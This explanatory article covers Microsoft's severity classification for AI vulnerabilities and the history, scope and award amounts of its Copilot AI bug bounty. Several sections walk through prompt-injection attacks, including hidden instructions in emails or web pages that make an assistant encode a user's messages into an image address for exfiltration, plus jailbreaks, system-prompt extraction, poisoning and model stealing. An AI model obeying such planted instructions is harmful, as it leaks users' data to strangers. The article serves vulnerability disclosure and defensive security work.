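# Microsoft's severity classification for AI vulnerabilities and its AI bug bounty

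## What is a bug bar, and why did Microsoft write one for AI?

The Microsoft Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems, informally the AI bug bar, is a table that sets out which flaws in Microsoft's AI products count as security vulnerabilities and how severe each one is. The Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC), which receives, rates and publishes vulnerabilities in the company's products, introduced it in August 2023. Since October of that year, Microsoft has also run an AI bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outside researchers who report vulnerabilities privately under set rules, and it uses the table to help decide which reports qualify. Microsoft already kept such tables for Windows and other ordinary software. The AI version applies the same practice to systems that can fail even when their code has no faults, and how well it works for them is an open question.

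### From report to fix

Under the rules in Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the vendor first, so that the vendor has the chance to issue a tested fix before anyone publishes the details. MSRC investigates the report with the team that makes the product, according to Microsoft's *How MSRC coordinates vulnerability research and disclosure while building community* (2025).

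According to Microsoft's guide for people who report flaws, staff first triage each report by checking whether it describes a security vulnerability, which typically takes up to two business days. A report that passes gets a case number and a case manager, and MSRC tries to reproduce the flaw and judge its severity, which can take another two weeks. Cases rated Important or Critical go to the product team for a fix. MSRC closes cases rated Moderate or Low, and the reporting portal then shows them as "Complete", though Microsoft warns that this does not mean anyone has fixed the flaw. For cases sent to the product team, the bounty team reviews the report for an award, and once the fix is out the researcher may publish and receives public credit.

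These steps overlap. Andrew Paverd, a principal research manager at Microsoft, said in The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast episode *Hunting for AI Bug Bounty* (2024) that engineers start on a fix while MSRC is still assessing severity.

In ordinary software, a vulnerability also gets a CVE, a public identifier that gives everyone the same name for it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of CVE-2020-0674, a flaw in Internet Explorer that let an attacker run code remotely. It scored 7.5 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an industry formula that scores vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. Some AI flaws had received CVEs by July 2024, but Paverd said then that the industry was still discussing which ones should qualify.

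Microsoft's own severity ratings use four words instead of a number. Its *Security Update Severity Rating System* defines each word by the worst theoretical outcome of exploiting the vulnerability. A separate index covers the likelihood of an attack.

| Severity level | Meaning, in brief | Advice to customers |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | An attacker's code could run without any action by the user, as with a self-spreading worm | Apply the update immediately |
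| Important | An attacker could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of user data, perhaps after the user has clicked through a warning | Apply it at the earliest opportunity |
| Moderate | Some factor, such as a required login or an unusual configuration, greatly reduces the impact | Consider applying it |
| Low | The nature of the affected component almost removes the impact | Evaluate whether to apply it |

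Definitions this general leave room for argument. A bug bar narrows it by listing, for each type of flaw, the circumstances that matter and the severity level that follows from them. In the Microsoft bar for Windows, a Word document that crashes the whole machine when someone opens it is a Moderate flaw, while a web page that crashes only the browser is a Low one. Microsoft's *SDL Security Bug Bar (Sample)* includes a grid that rates attacks that knock out a server by whether the attacker has to log in, whether the feature is common (on by default, or in use by more than 10 percent of users) and whether the server recovers by itself. A flaw is Important if it lets an anonymous attacker take down a common service until an administrator restarts it. If the same attack needs a login, the flaw is Moderate, which is below the threshold for a fix under MSRC's current rules.

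The table determines what engineers work on, and a researcher who has submitted a report has reason to care which row it falls in. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) lists disputes over severity among the problems that earlier research had found between bug hunters and vendors, along with slow replies and thin feedback. Changing the bar would also change Microsoft's own workload. In May 2026, as AI tools were finding flaws faster than before and the monthly updates were growing, Microsoft's *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (2026) announced that the company was not changing its bug bar or its criteria for when a flaw needs a fix for now.

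### The supplement of 2019

The typical flaw in the ordinary bar lets someone run code, read files or gain privileges without authorization. Attacks on machine learning often involve no intrusion, and Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) made this central to their taxonomy, *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*. In seven of the eleven kinds of deliberate attack they listed, the attacker does not violate the traditional notion of access. In their example of model stealing, researchers copied a credit-risk model hosted by the company BigML in ten minutes, using 1,150 queries that any paying customer could have sent. Poisoning, the corruption of a model through its training data, can also work without intrusion. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter, so an attacker needed only to be a user of the platform.

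Microsoft first tried to fit such attacks into its bug handling in November 2019, with a supplement that its documentation index lists as *AI/ML pivots to the Security Development Lifecycle bug bar* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019). Andrew Marshall, Jugal Parikh, Emre Kiciman and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar wrote it for a working group of Aether, the internal committee that advises Microsoft's engineers on responsible AI. The Security Development Lifecycle is the set of engineering practices that Microsoft built up after the Code Red worm of 2001, when it stopped developing new software for two months to fix known security bugs. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) explains that the supplement was for incident responders, who needed a systematic way to triage attacks on machine learning. Developers got a separate guide to anticipating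 threats.

Marshall and colleagues organised the supplement by threat. It has nine, almost all taken straight from the taxonomy, each with a description and usually an example:

- data poisoning, as when someone submits a rival's antivirus program as malware until a model learns to block it
- model stealing
- model inversion, which recovers private training data such as faces
- adversarial examples in the physical world, as when coloured light on a stop sign hides it from a self-driving car
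- attacks on the supply chain of shared models
- backdoored algorithms from a malicious provider
- neural net reprogramming
- adversarial perturbation, which disguises an input so that the model misjudges it
- membership inference, which reveals whether a given person's record was in the training data

They left out accidental failures altogether, since the purpose was to handle attacks that would lead to a security incident or a fix.

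The supplement originally had severity ratings too. Siva Kumar and colleagues described a bar that placed the new vulnerabilities alongside traditional ones and gave each a level "such as critical, important", so that a report could trigger the same kind of response as any other bug. The current edition has no ratings and refers readers to the MSRC table instead.

It is doubtful that anyone outside Microsoft was ready for this. For their 2020 paper, Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations, most of them in security-sensitive fields. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 did not secure their machine learning systems. Marshall and Siva Kumar co-wrote both the supplement and the paper, which came out three months later, yet in the paper they and their colleagues conceded that it was not clear how to score machine learning vulnerabilities for risk and impact. When asked which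 attack would hurt them most, ten organisations chose poisoning and none chose reprogramming, in which an attacker uses a crafted query to turn a system to a task its creator never intended. That result looks odd in hindsight, because within a few years security researchers were talking about a close relative of reprogramming more than any other attack.

### The classification of August 2023

Prompt injection means getting instructions into a model's input that make it produce output its operator or user did not intend. It works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on in a single stream of text. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page of pancake recipes, and the page's owner has hidden a line telling any AI reader to answer in rhyme. If the summary comes back in rhyme, the injection has worked. The rhyme is harmless, but the assistant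 has followed a stranger's instruction while working for its user, and the hidden line could instead have given instructions about the user's email.

By 2023 Microsoft had a chatbot of this type, Bing Chat (later Copilot), in public use, and wanted outsiders to test it. Paverd says this called for a new bug bar because a bounty program needs a clear definition of a bug before it can pay for one. Microsoft published *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* on the MSRC blog on 8 August 2023, under Paverd's account, anpaverd. Its stated aim was to give outside researchers and Microsoft's engineers a common framework for discussing the impact of a report, in more detail than earlier guides. It added three categories to the existing bar.

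**Inference manipulation** meant changing a model's response to an individual request without changing the model. It covered two types of flaw, one of which Microsoft called "command injection", deliberately avoiding "prompt injection". The new term was narrower because the injected words had to change the model's behaviour substantially. Microsoft did not count getting words into a prompt as a vulnerability in itself, since any web page that an assistant reads does that. An instruction that set the model to a completely different task qualified, but irrelevant information did not. The rhyming pancakes would be a marginal case, since the assistant still delivers its summary. The term was also broader because it included commands that aren't text, such as a specially crafted image that steers a model that accepts pictures. However, security engineers already used "command injection" for an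 older flaw in which an attacker slips operating-system commands into a program's input. The current Microsoft table has gone back to "prompt injection".

The other type was input perturbation, in which an attacker alters a valid input so that the model gives a wrong output. For example, an attacker might add noise to a normal X-ray until a classifier labels it abnormal. Microsoft required a clear alteration, consistently wrong outputs and a demonstrable effect on security. Models often misread photographs, and without these conditions every such error would be a security case.

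**Model manipulation** covered interference during training. An attacker might tamper with the model's architecture, training code or settings (model poisoning), or with the data before training (data poisoning). Microsoft required researchers to show an effect on the final model that would have been absent without the poisoning. A backdoor counted if the researcher could show that it persisted into the finished model and that specific inputs could trigger it. The announcement doesn't explain why Microsoft required proof of an effect, but a plausible reason is that bad training data alone is weak evidence of a flaw. Anyone can put a misleading page on the web where a company may collect it for training, and most such pages presumably have no noticeable effect among billions of others. Researchers seldom have access to the training process, so they may find it hard to show what the model would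 have been like without the poisoning.

In both these categories, Microsoft did not count an effect on the attacker alone as a security vulnerability. An example is a user who talks a chatbot into giving a strange answer that only that user sees. Severity rose when the manipulated answer reached other people or fed into decisions about them. The rule follows from what security ratings measure, which is the harm one party can do to another. Microsoft asked researchers to send the excluded cases to the product's feedback channel, like other bugs that have nothing to do with security. The rule excluded a large share of what people were then posting as screenshots, including answers that were offensive or dangerous in themselves.

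**Inferential information disclosure** meant working out secret information by querying the model. This could be whether a certain record was in the training data, a sensitive attribute of such a record, or a property of the data as a whole. It could also be the model's architecture or weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), or another user's inputs. Because an inference can be wrong, the category applied only if an attacker could reach a sufficient level of confidence or accuracy, for which the announcement gave no figure. Severity depended on how sensitive the information was, under the same data classification Microsoft used for its online services.

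### What stayed with the old categories

Microsoft presented the AI bug bar as an update to its existing classification, not as a complete list of what can go wrong with an AI system. Many flaws in AI products still fit the existing categories. The announcement gave three examples: copying a model's weights from a misconfigured storage account is information disclosure, overwriting the stored weights is tampering, and making the model respond slowly is denial of service.

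The route of an attack determines whether it falls under the AI table or the older categories. An attacker can steal a model's weights through a misconfigured storage account or by sending the model thousands of queries, and only the queries fall under the AI table. Teams that have fixed misconfigured storage accounts for years can therefore use the same methods when the file inside is a neural network, and the new table stays short. The division is less clear when an attack uses both routes. Paverd thought these mixed attacks were perhaps the most interesting place to look, and the reports he singled out in 2024 were of this type, with a prompt injection that got private data out to the attacker. The injection is specific to AI, but the data may leave through a conventional weakness.

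Microsoft used the same distinction to relate its categories to three public taxonomies: MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems; the OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications, a list of leading risks from a software security foundation; and the taxonomy of adversarial machine learning from NIST, the US standards institute. It said its categories complemented these taxonomies and were similar in many ways, but did not always match them one to one. Several OWASP entries matched the new categories directly, while others already fell under the ordinary ones. The new categories were also broader than the OWASP list, because Microsoft meant them for all kinds of AI models, not just language models.

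## How does Microsoft decide how severe an AI flaw is?

Microsoft's AI bug bar, an undated table of severity ratings, had two categories in June 2026: inference manipulation and inferential information disclosure. MSRC describes the ratings as guidelines for triage. The rating for an attack that manipulates a model's response depends on what the attacker gains and whether the victim has to do anything. The rating for an attack that extracts secrets from a model depends mostly on how sensitive the secrets are.

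### Manipulated responses

The current Microsoft table defines prompt injection as the ability to inject instructions that make a model generate unintended output "resulting in a specific security impact". There are three possible outcomes:

- **Critical**, if the attacker can take another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, and the attack is zero-click, meaning that it succeeds without any action by the victim
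- **Important**, if the attacker can do the same things but the victim has to help, for example by clicking once or more
- **no severity level**, if the attacker can only influence the output; in place of a level, the severity column has the words "Content-related issue"

The line between Critical and Important resembles the one in Microsoft's general ratings, where a Critical flaw lets code run without any action by the user. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) describes how the same injection can fall on either side of that line. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts instructions to find and send out private data in material the model processes for somebody else, such as an email or a shared document. The injection can make the assistant write an image tag whose address points to the attacker's server and has the stolen data encoded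 in it. The browser then sends the data when it requests the image for display. If the assistant instead writes an ordinary link with the same kind of address, nothing leaves until the user clicks. By the table's test, the image is Critical and the link is Important.

Microsoft says the image leak happens without any user interaction, even though in its typical scenario the victim has asked the assistant to summarise a page. This suggests that only a step beyond ordinary use of the assistant counts as interaction. The table doesn't distinguish between one click and several, although the AI bounty's rules exclude flaws that need "extensive or unlikely user actions".

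The privileged actions an attacker can trigger depend on what the assistant can do. An assistant that can send messages might send phishing links to the victim's colleagues, and the messages would pass the usual checks for forged senders because they came from the victim's account. One that can run commands might run the attacker's, perhaps with all of the victim's permissions. Microsoft sometimes guards against this by requiring the user's consent. For example, Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to approve and send it. If an attacker could still trick the user into approving, the flaw would presumably be rated Important instead of Critical because it requires that approval.

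Microsoft argues that the injection itself shouldn't be rated because people put text into a model's input to influence its output, so influence alone can't be a flaw. Detecting every injection with certainty is also still an unsolved research problem. Microsoft says it designs its systems so that an injection that gets through does no harm, by limiting the data an assistant can reach and blocking known ways for that data to leave. It compares this to the protections that stop attackers from exploiting memory bugs in ordinary software. Rating the impact suits this approach because engineers can block a route and check that it is blocked, whereas treating every successful injection as a vulnerability would leave MSRC with cases that nobody knew how to resolve.

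The same three outcomes apply to input perturbation, but they fit it less well. The table's example is an image that an attacker has altered so that a classifier mislabels it. If the classifier controls a login by face recognition, the attacker may be able to act as someone else, and the flaw has a severity level. But noise that makes a normal X-ray look abnormal, the sort of attack Microsoft had in mind in 2023, doesn't take data or use anyone's privileges. Under a literal reading of the table, it is a content-related issue, regardless of how much it harms the patient. Microsoft seems to have written the table more for assistants than for the decision-making systems that perturbation mainly threatens.

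### Secrets drawn out of a model

As in 2023, inferential information disclosure counts only if the attacker can be sufficiently confident or accurate. For example, an attacker might have a list of 1,000 patients and want to know which 500 of them had records in a model's training data. Guessing would get about 500 right. A method that got 550 right would show that the model leaks something but reveal very little about any one patient, while a method that got 990 right would expose nearly all of them. Without a published figure for the threshold, a researcher can't be sure in advance that a finding meets it.

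The table's examples for two of the flaws add the condition that the attacker couldn't have learned the same thing without the model. A model that repeats a famous poem from its training data doesn't meet this condition, because the attacker could have found the poem in a library.

If the inference is good enough, the rating depends on how sensitive the data is. The AI table takes its four data classes from Microsoft's classification for online services, which defines the top two by the harm that disclosing, modifying or destroying the data would do to the business or its shareholders, partners or customers. Another edition of that classification has the same definitions.

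| Data class | Meaning | Microsoft's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Highly Confidential | The most critical data, whose exposure would do significant business harm | Payment data, customer data, software tokens |
| Confidential | Sensitive business data, whose exposure would do moderate business harm | Confidential source code, release schedules, business account data |
| General | Business data not meant for the public | Postcodes not tied to a person, media shown under a non-disclosure agreement, real-time location data |
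| Public | Data meant for the public | Open source code, announced financial reports |

Surprisingly, Microsoft puts real-time location in the same class as a postcode with no name attached, although someone could use a person's live location to harm them. Microsoft calls the classes general guidelines and allows exceptions case by case.

Six types of flaw use the classes. In all six, Highly Confidential and Confidential data lead to the same rating.

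| What the attacker does | Highly Confidential or Confidential | General | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference: finds out whether a record was in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Property inference: learns something sensitive about the training data as a whole | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Attribute inference: fills in an unknown detail of a training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
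| Training data reconstruction: recovers individual records | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Model stealing: extracts the architecture or weights, or builds a working copy | Critical | Important | Low |
| Input extraction: recovers what another user typed | Important | Low | Low |

Membership inference probably ranks below attribute inference because it only confirms a guess, while attribute inference tells the attacker something new. But if a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients, confirming that a neighbour's record was in the data also reveals the neighbour's diagnosis. As membership inference, that flaw would be rated Moderate, and MSRC closes Moderate cases without sending them for a fix.

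Model stealing is the only flaw in the group that can be rated Critical. Copying a confidential model through its answers would therefore rank as more severe than recovering customers' records from it. This ranking makes sense if severity measures harm to the business, since the weights may be among the most valuable things a company owns, but it is harder to defend from the customers' point of view.

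Severity depends as much on how data is exposed as on what the data is. In the online services classification, a missing access control that exposes another customer's sensitive data is Critical, but reconstructing the same data from a model is at most Important. Microsoft doesn't explain the difference. It may be because training data usually comes out of a model in fragments, with errors, while an open database exposes everything. The rows for prompt injection don't mention data classes at all. A zero-click injection that takes another user's data is Critical, with no exception for data that isn't sensitive.

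Many reports involve more than one route, and since February 2025 MSRC has had two severity tables for its consumer Copilot products. In *Exciting updates to the Copilot (AI) Bounty Program* (2025), Microsoft added the online services classification to the AI one so that conventional web flaws in Copilot would be treated as they are in other online services. The announcement doesn't specify which rating prevails when the two tables give a report different ratings.

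### Content-related issues

Microsoft classifies harmful or misleading output separately, as either in scope or out of scope, without severity levels. It assesses these content-related issues under its Responsible AI principles, which concern matters such as fairness, safety and transparency. According to its bounty page, Microsoft gives no awards for inaccurate or offensive chat answers and directs people to report offensive ones through a separate channel.

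The bug bar gives no severity level to an offensive joke, or even to a deliberate attack that only skews an answer. Microsoft (2026) described such an attack in March, in guidance on detecting prompt abuse. An analyst asks an AI tool to summarise a news article, and someone has added an instruction to the end of the article's web address telling the tool to make the summary highly negative. The tool runs no code, sends no email and passes no data to outsiders, but it produces a biased summary that looks trustworthy, even though the analyst has done nothing unsafe. Microsoft acknowledged that this can have meaningful effects in a company, including on its decisions.

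Other vendors make a similar distinction. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, of which only 18 percent explicitly addressed AI security. Among the policies that dealt with AI flaws, 71 percent covered prompt injection, 45 percent harmful output, 27 percent jailbreaking and 17 percent hallucination. The paper also found that most public AI incidents concern content safety, while vendors and academic researchers concentrate on technical vulnerabilities. A severity table that excludes content therefore doesn't cover many public incidents.

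Microsoft may not have meant the bar to focus on security issues permanently. Paverd told The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast in 2024 that this was the focus "at the moment" and that there was a plan to think more broadly.

### What has changed since 2023

The most visible change is that Microsoft has gone back to the name "prompt injection". The current definition requires a security impact, which resolves Microsoft's earlier worry about the term and lets the company use the standard name.

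The more important change is that an attacker now has to get data or use someone's privileges for a flaw to be rated. In 2023 the test was whether the model's behaviour changed substantially. The skewed news summary would have had a good claim to a rating under that rule, because the analyst sees it and may act on it. Piao and colleagues describe two views of AI flaws that help to explain the shift. One is that AI flaws are special because they exploit rules that a model has inferred from data, and so fall outside the usual ways of thinking about threats. The other is that only the outcome matters, so a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model. Microsoft has moved towards the second view, which makes AI reports easier to compare with ordinary ones but sets aside harms that have no counterpart in ordinary software.

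Microsoft's table no longer includes model manipulation. An intermediate version still had the category and rated poisoning either Critical, if the model made decisions affecting other users or generated content for them, or Low, if only the attacker was affected. Microsoft's bounty page still listed awards for model manipulation after a revision in late November 2024. It is unclear why Microsoft dropped the category. Lack of concern is an unlikely reason, because poisoning was the attack that organisations feared most when Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed them. Perhaps outside researchers sent in few reports that could prove an effect on the finished model. Altering a finished model's weights still counts as tampering, but the table no longer has a row for planting bad data on the public web for a future model to learn from.

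Microsoft has also changed how it classifies the extraction of system prompts. In 2023 the severity depended on how confidential the prompt was. The intermediate version replaced this with "Not in scope" for a prompt of any classification, without giving a reason, and Microsoft now says that extracting a system prompt is not a vulnerability. A model asked for its instructions may invent some, and the bounty page excludes hallucinations in which the model "supposedly" leaks its prompt. Instructions are also hard to keep secret from users who can question the model repeatedly, and a leak does less harm to a company that already treats them as public.

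### Four invented reports

A researcher sends a test account an email with an instruction in white text on a white background. When the account's owner asks the assistant what came in that morning, the assistant reads the email, gathers the latest messages and puts them into the address of an image. The browser fetches the image, which sends the messages to the attacker. Microsoft rates this flaw Critical because the attacker gets another user's data without the victim doing anything more. If the assistant used a link instead of an image, the victim would have to click it, and the flaw would be rated Important.

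The attack might work only once in twenty tries, though, because the model's output is partly random. Under the AI table, MSRC can consider ease of exploitation as well as impact, and Microsoft (2026) repeated in May that severity rests on "real-world impact and exploitability". This is somewhat at odds with Microsoft's general rating system, which defines severity by the worst theoretical outcome and rates likelihood in a separate index. It is also unclear how a low success rate should affect severity, because each attempt is likely to fail but an attacker can send the email to ten thousand people.

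Jailbreaking means wording a request so that a model drops its restrictions. If a user persuades a chatbot to play a character with no rules, and it gives instructions for picking a lock, this is a content-related issue at most, because no one else's data or privileges are involved. The bounty rules also exclude injections whose output only the attacker sees. Far more dangerous instructions wouldn't change the result, because the severity table measures harm to other users of the product, not harm to the world. If the jailbreak also let the user read a stranger's files, the flaw would get a severity rating.

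Suppose a company has trained a support assistant on complaint letters, and a researcher gets it to reproduce one, including the customer's account details. MSRC would first need to know that the letter is real and the copy accurate enough, since a language model can also invent a convincing letter. After that, the rating depends on the class of the data. Customer data is Highly Confidential, so the flaw would be Important. If the researcher could show only that a particular letter had been in the training data, the flaw would be Moderate. If the letters had come from a public customer forum, it would be Low. If the researcher had found the letters in an unprotected storage account, the AI table wouldn't apply, and the report could be Critical under the online services classification.

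If a researcher gets an assistant to print its system prompt (its standing instructions) word for word and proves that the text is authentic, Microsoft does not consider this a vulnerability, regardless of how secret the operator thought the instructions were.

The case is harder if the system prompt contains a working password for a customer database. Extracting the prompt is still not a vulnerability, but putting the password there was a mistake, and using it would expose other people's data. MSRC would probably treat the exposed database as a conventional flaw. It can do so because Microsoft reserves the right to classify anything the table doesn't cover at its discretion, and to change the classifications at any time.

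## What does the AI bounty pay for, and how much?

A report has to reach a certain severity level to earn money from Microsoft's AI bounty. The amount depends on the severity, the type of vulnerability, and how thoroughly the researcher has documented it. In late 2024, a well-documented report of a Critical inference manipulation, the category that includes prompt injection, earned $30,000. By May 2026 it earned $8,000. The bounty paid up to $30,000 for code injection, a long-known flaw in which an attacker gets a program to run the attacker's own code.

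### From Bing to Copilot

Microsoft launched the program on 12 October 2023 at BlueHat, its security conference, after a trial challenge for invited researchers. Microsoft (2023) limited it at first to the AI features of Bing: Bing Chat, Bing Chat for Enterprise and Bing Image Creator on the web, and the versions of Bing built into the Edge browser, the Start app and Skype. Awards ran from $2,000 to $15,000. According to ITPro's *New Bing AI bug bounty program offers rewards of up to $15,000*, researchers could qualify by accessing chat histories, or by bypassing Bing Chat's limits on its behaviour or session length. Bypassing those limits would probably earn nothing now, because users who do so in their own chats affect nobody else.

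The scope then changed with the product's name, becoming Microsoft Copilot in April 2024. That November Microsoft doubled the top award to $30,000 and, a week later, deleted the program's own list of qualifying flaws and referred researchers to the AI bug bar. In January 2025 it added new types of vulnerability to the award table. In February it added Copilot on WhatsApp and Telegram, began paying for Moderate flaws, and renamed the program the Copilot Bounty Program. By then the program covered conventional software flaws in Copilot as well as AI flaws. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Expands Copilot Bug Bounty Program, Increases Payouts* listed the flaws that qualified, and most were conventional ones such as SQL injection and improper access control.

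In September 2025 Microsoft removed the awards for model manipulation to match its bug bar, which no longer included that category. The award table therefore no longer lists an award for finding a way to poison Copilot's training data.

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* now covers Copilot on the web at copilot.microsoft.com and copilot.ai, in Edge (including its Copilot Mode), in the Windows, iOS and Android apps, and on WhatsApp and Telegram. These are all consumer products, and researchers must test them with a personal account.

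### The gap at Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the workplace version of Copilot, built into Outlook, Teams, Word and the other office programs. It had its own bounty for only a month, from 17 February to 18 March 2026, and Microsoft restricted it to researchers taking part in Zero Day Quest, an annual hacking competition. The awards for AI flaws were the same as for the consumer Copilot, except that Moderate flaws earned nothing.

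It is unclear which program now covers Microsoft 365 Copilot. In 2024 Microsoft told researchers that it would consider flaws in Copilot's related online services under its general bounty for Microsoft 365. But as of November 2026, Microsoft's *M365 Bounty Program* does not include Microsoft 365 Copilot in its list of covered services. The program uses only the online services table to rate severity, and its award table includes neither of the AI categories.

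The remaining route appears to be a policy called In Scope by Default, which Tom Gallagher, MSRC's vice president of engineering, announced in Microsoft's *Evolving our approach to coordinated security research* (December 2025). Any critical vulnerability with a "direct and demonstrable impact" on Microsoft's online services can now earn an award, even if no program exists or the faulty code belongs to someone else. That should include a zero-click prompt injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An injection that needs a click from the victim is rated only Important, and the announcement includes no promise of an award for those. The researcher might do better to present the leak as a conventional information disclosure in, say, the online version of Outlook, since the Microsoft 365 program pays up to $6,000 for an information disclosure rated Important. The short-lived Copilot bounty paid at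 most $4,000 for an Important injection.

Microsoft sorts reports into programs itself and tells researchers not to worry about where theirs belongs, so the gap may matter less in practice than it seems to. Still, researchers deciding whether to spend a month on a product can't look up how much they might be paid. That lack of information is odd for the version of Copilot that works with companies' email and documents.

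A separate program covers AI flaws in Dynamics 365 and Power Platform, Microsoft's business applications and its tools for building them. It pays $500 to $30,000, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft is paying out some huge rewards for spotting AI security issues*.

### What qualifies

For the consumer Copilot, the bounty covers only vulnerabilities that Microsoft doesn't already know about, that still work on the latest version, and that rate at least Moderate under either the AI bug bar or the table for online services. Microsoft also asks for a description of the attack's route and for the conversation ID, which the researcher gets by typing "/id" into the chat. The ID presumably lets engineers look up the conversation.

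Microsoft's rules in 2024 encouraged researchers to prove that an attack reaches another user's data by setting up a few test accounts and using one to attack another. The rules prohibited them from touching data that wasn't theirs. This approach works well for prompt injection but badly for inferential information disclosure, where the secrets are often Microsoft's own. The Zero Day Quest rules list the extraction of training data, model architectures and model weights as examples of access that needs explicit permission, and they forbid automated testing that generates excessive traffic. The award for model stealing, which can take thousands of queries, may therefore be hard to claim without breaking the rules.

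Several of the exclusions follow from the bug bar. Microsoft does not pay for injections that affect only the attacker, leaks of the system prompt, or content-related issues, though researchers can still report content-related issues to MSRC by selecting "AI derived harm" in its portal. Microsoft also excludes attacks that slow a service down or take it offline, although these are vulnerabilities under its older categories.

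The program covers other third-party components, but researchers must report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a flaw is in the model or in the product around it. If Copilot follows a hidden instruction and then leaks an email, the model caused the first failure and the product caused the second. A researcher who can demonstrate the leak presumably has a case for Microsoft, but showing only that Copilot followed the instruction probably isn't enough.

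Microsoft also normally pays nothing for "vulnerability patterns or categories" against which it is already preparing broad mitigations. More examples of a weakness don't help a team that is already fixing it. But attacks on language models tend to follow patterns, and a new prompt injection often differs from the last one mainly in its wording or in how it extracts data. In the Microsoft 365 program, Microsoft names some of the excluded patterns, such as flaws that rely on a particular misconfiguration of Akamai, a content delivery network. It names none for Copilot, so a researcher could spend weeks on an attack and then learn that Microsoft was already preparing mitigations for the whole category.

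### The price of a prompt injection

In October 2023, Microsoft paid $15,000 for a report of a Critical inference manipulation flaw with documentation of the highest grade. The award rose to $30,000 on 19 November 2024, but by May 2026 it had fallen by almost three quarters, to $8,000. That is less than the $12,000 Microsoft offered under the November 2024 table for even the lowest grade of report on the same flaw.

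The award for model manipulation most likely fell on 16 May 2025. The November 2024 award table listed the same amounts for all three AI categories, and in February 2025 Techzine's *Microsoft increases bug bounty rewards for Copilot security vulnerabilities* still placed model manipulation among the highest-paid flaws. By February 2026, the temporary bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot was offering $8,000. Between February 2025 and February 2026, the program's revision history has only one entry about changed amounts, dated 16 May 2025, which reads "Updated bounty award table".

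Microsoft doesn't seem to have explained the reduction. In its review of the year to June 2025, it described how it had expanded the Copilot program but did not mention that some prices had gone down.

The table of May 2026 shows where the AI categories ended up. These are the awards for reports of the highest quality:

| Type of vulnerability | Critical | Important | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
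| Code injection | $30,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| Server-side request forgery (getting a server to send requests for the attacker) | $20,000 | $10,000 | $3,000 |
| Information disclosure by conventional means | $12,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| Cross-site scripting (running the attacker's script in a victim's browser) | $8,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| Inference manipulation | $8,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| Inferential information disclosure | $8,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |

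No vulnerability type in the full table pays less than the two AI categories. An Important code injection earns two and a half times as much as a Critical prompt injection, so severity is a poor guide to the award across types. A researcher who extracts a secret from Copilot can earn $12,000 if they used an ordinary vulnerability, but $8,000 if they inferred it by questioning the model.

Several reasonable arguments support these prices. An attacker who can run code on a server may be able to reach everything the server can, whereas an injected prompt usually reaches only what the assistant can. Prompt injections may also be easier to find, and a company doesn't need to pay $30,000 for something people will report for $8,000. The match with cross-site scripting also makes sense, because in both attacks a program the victim trusts treats a stranger's text as instructions. In November 2024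 the table had only AI categories, and Microsoft may have set the prices high to attract people to a new field. Once the table also included conventional flaws, Microsoft had to decide how much AI flaws were worth relative to them. These explanations are guesses, since Microsoft gave no reasons to researchers who had planned around the old price.

The bounty table lists $1,000 for Moderate inference manipulation, but the bug bar doesn't rate any inference manipulation Moderate, so on a literal reading nobody can earn that award. Researchers can earn the Moderate award for inferential information disclosure, since membership inference can be Moderate. Microsoft may then pay for a flaw that MSRC doesn't normally send to engineers to fix.

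When one report qualifies for several awards, the researcher gets only the highest. For example, if an instruction hidden in a web page makes Copilot run an attacker's code on a Microsoft server, the report describes an inference manipulation worth $8,000 and a code injection worth $30,000, and the researcher gets $30,000. Microsoft applies the same rule when a report fits more than one bounty program. Conventional flaws pay at least as much as AI flaws of the same severity, so the conventional part of a mixed attack usually determines the award. Researchers therefore have good reason to follow an injection until it reaches a conventional flaw.

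### Complete or Not Complete

Until October 2026, Microsoft sorted reports into three grades of quality. It did so because, according to its *Example Report Submissions to the MSRC*, the time needed to assess a vulnerability depends heavily on the information in the report. Under the May 2026 table, a report of a Critical inference manipulation vulnerability earned $8,000, $5,000 or $2,000, depending on its grade.

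Microsoft (2026) replaced the three grades with two, Complete and Not Complete, for all reports submitted from 8 a.m. Pacific Time on 20 October. A Complete report contains:

- clear steps to reproduce the flaw, and a reliable proof of concept with nothing superfluous in it
- the type of vulnerability and an accurate technical analysis, including the root cause as far as possible
- the product and version affected, and the component where that applies
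- the conditions an attack needs, and what an attacker would gain
- any further evidence that Microsoft requires for that type of flaw

A report is Not Complete if any required element is missing. Microsoft judges completeness on the initial submission, so a researcher can't count on fixing an omission later, even if MSRC asks for more information. Completeness has no bearing on severity, so a Complete report can still describe a flaw that earns nothing.

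A Complete report can earn ten times as much as one graded Not Complete. In its Microsoft 365 program, Microsoft now pays $8,000 for a Complete report of a Critical cross-site scripting flaw and $800 for a Not Complete one, and the ratio is the same for every other type of flaw in that table. The gap was smaller under the old grades. For a Critical inference manipulation in Copilot, the best grade paid two and a half times as much as the worst in November 2024, and four times as much in May 2026.

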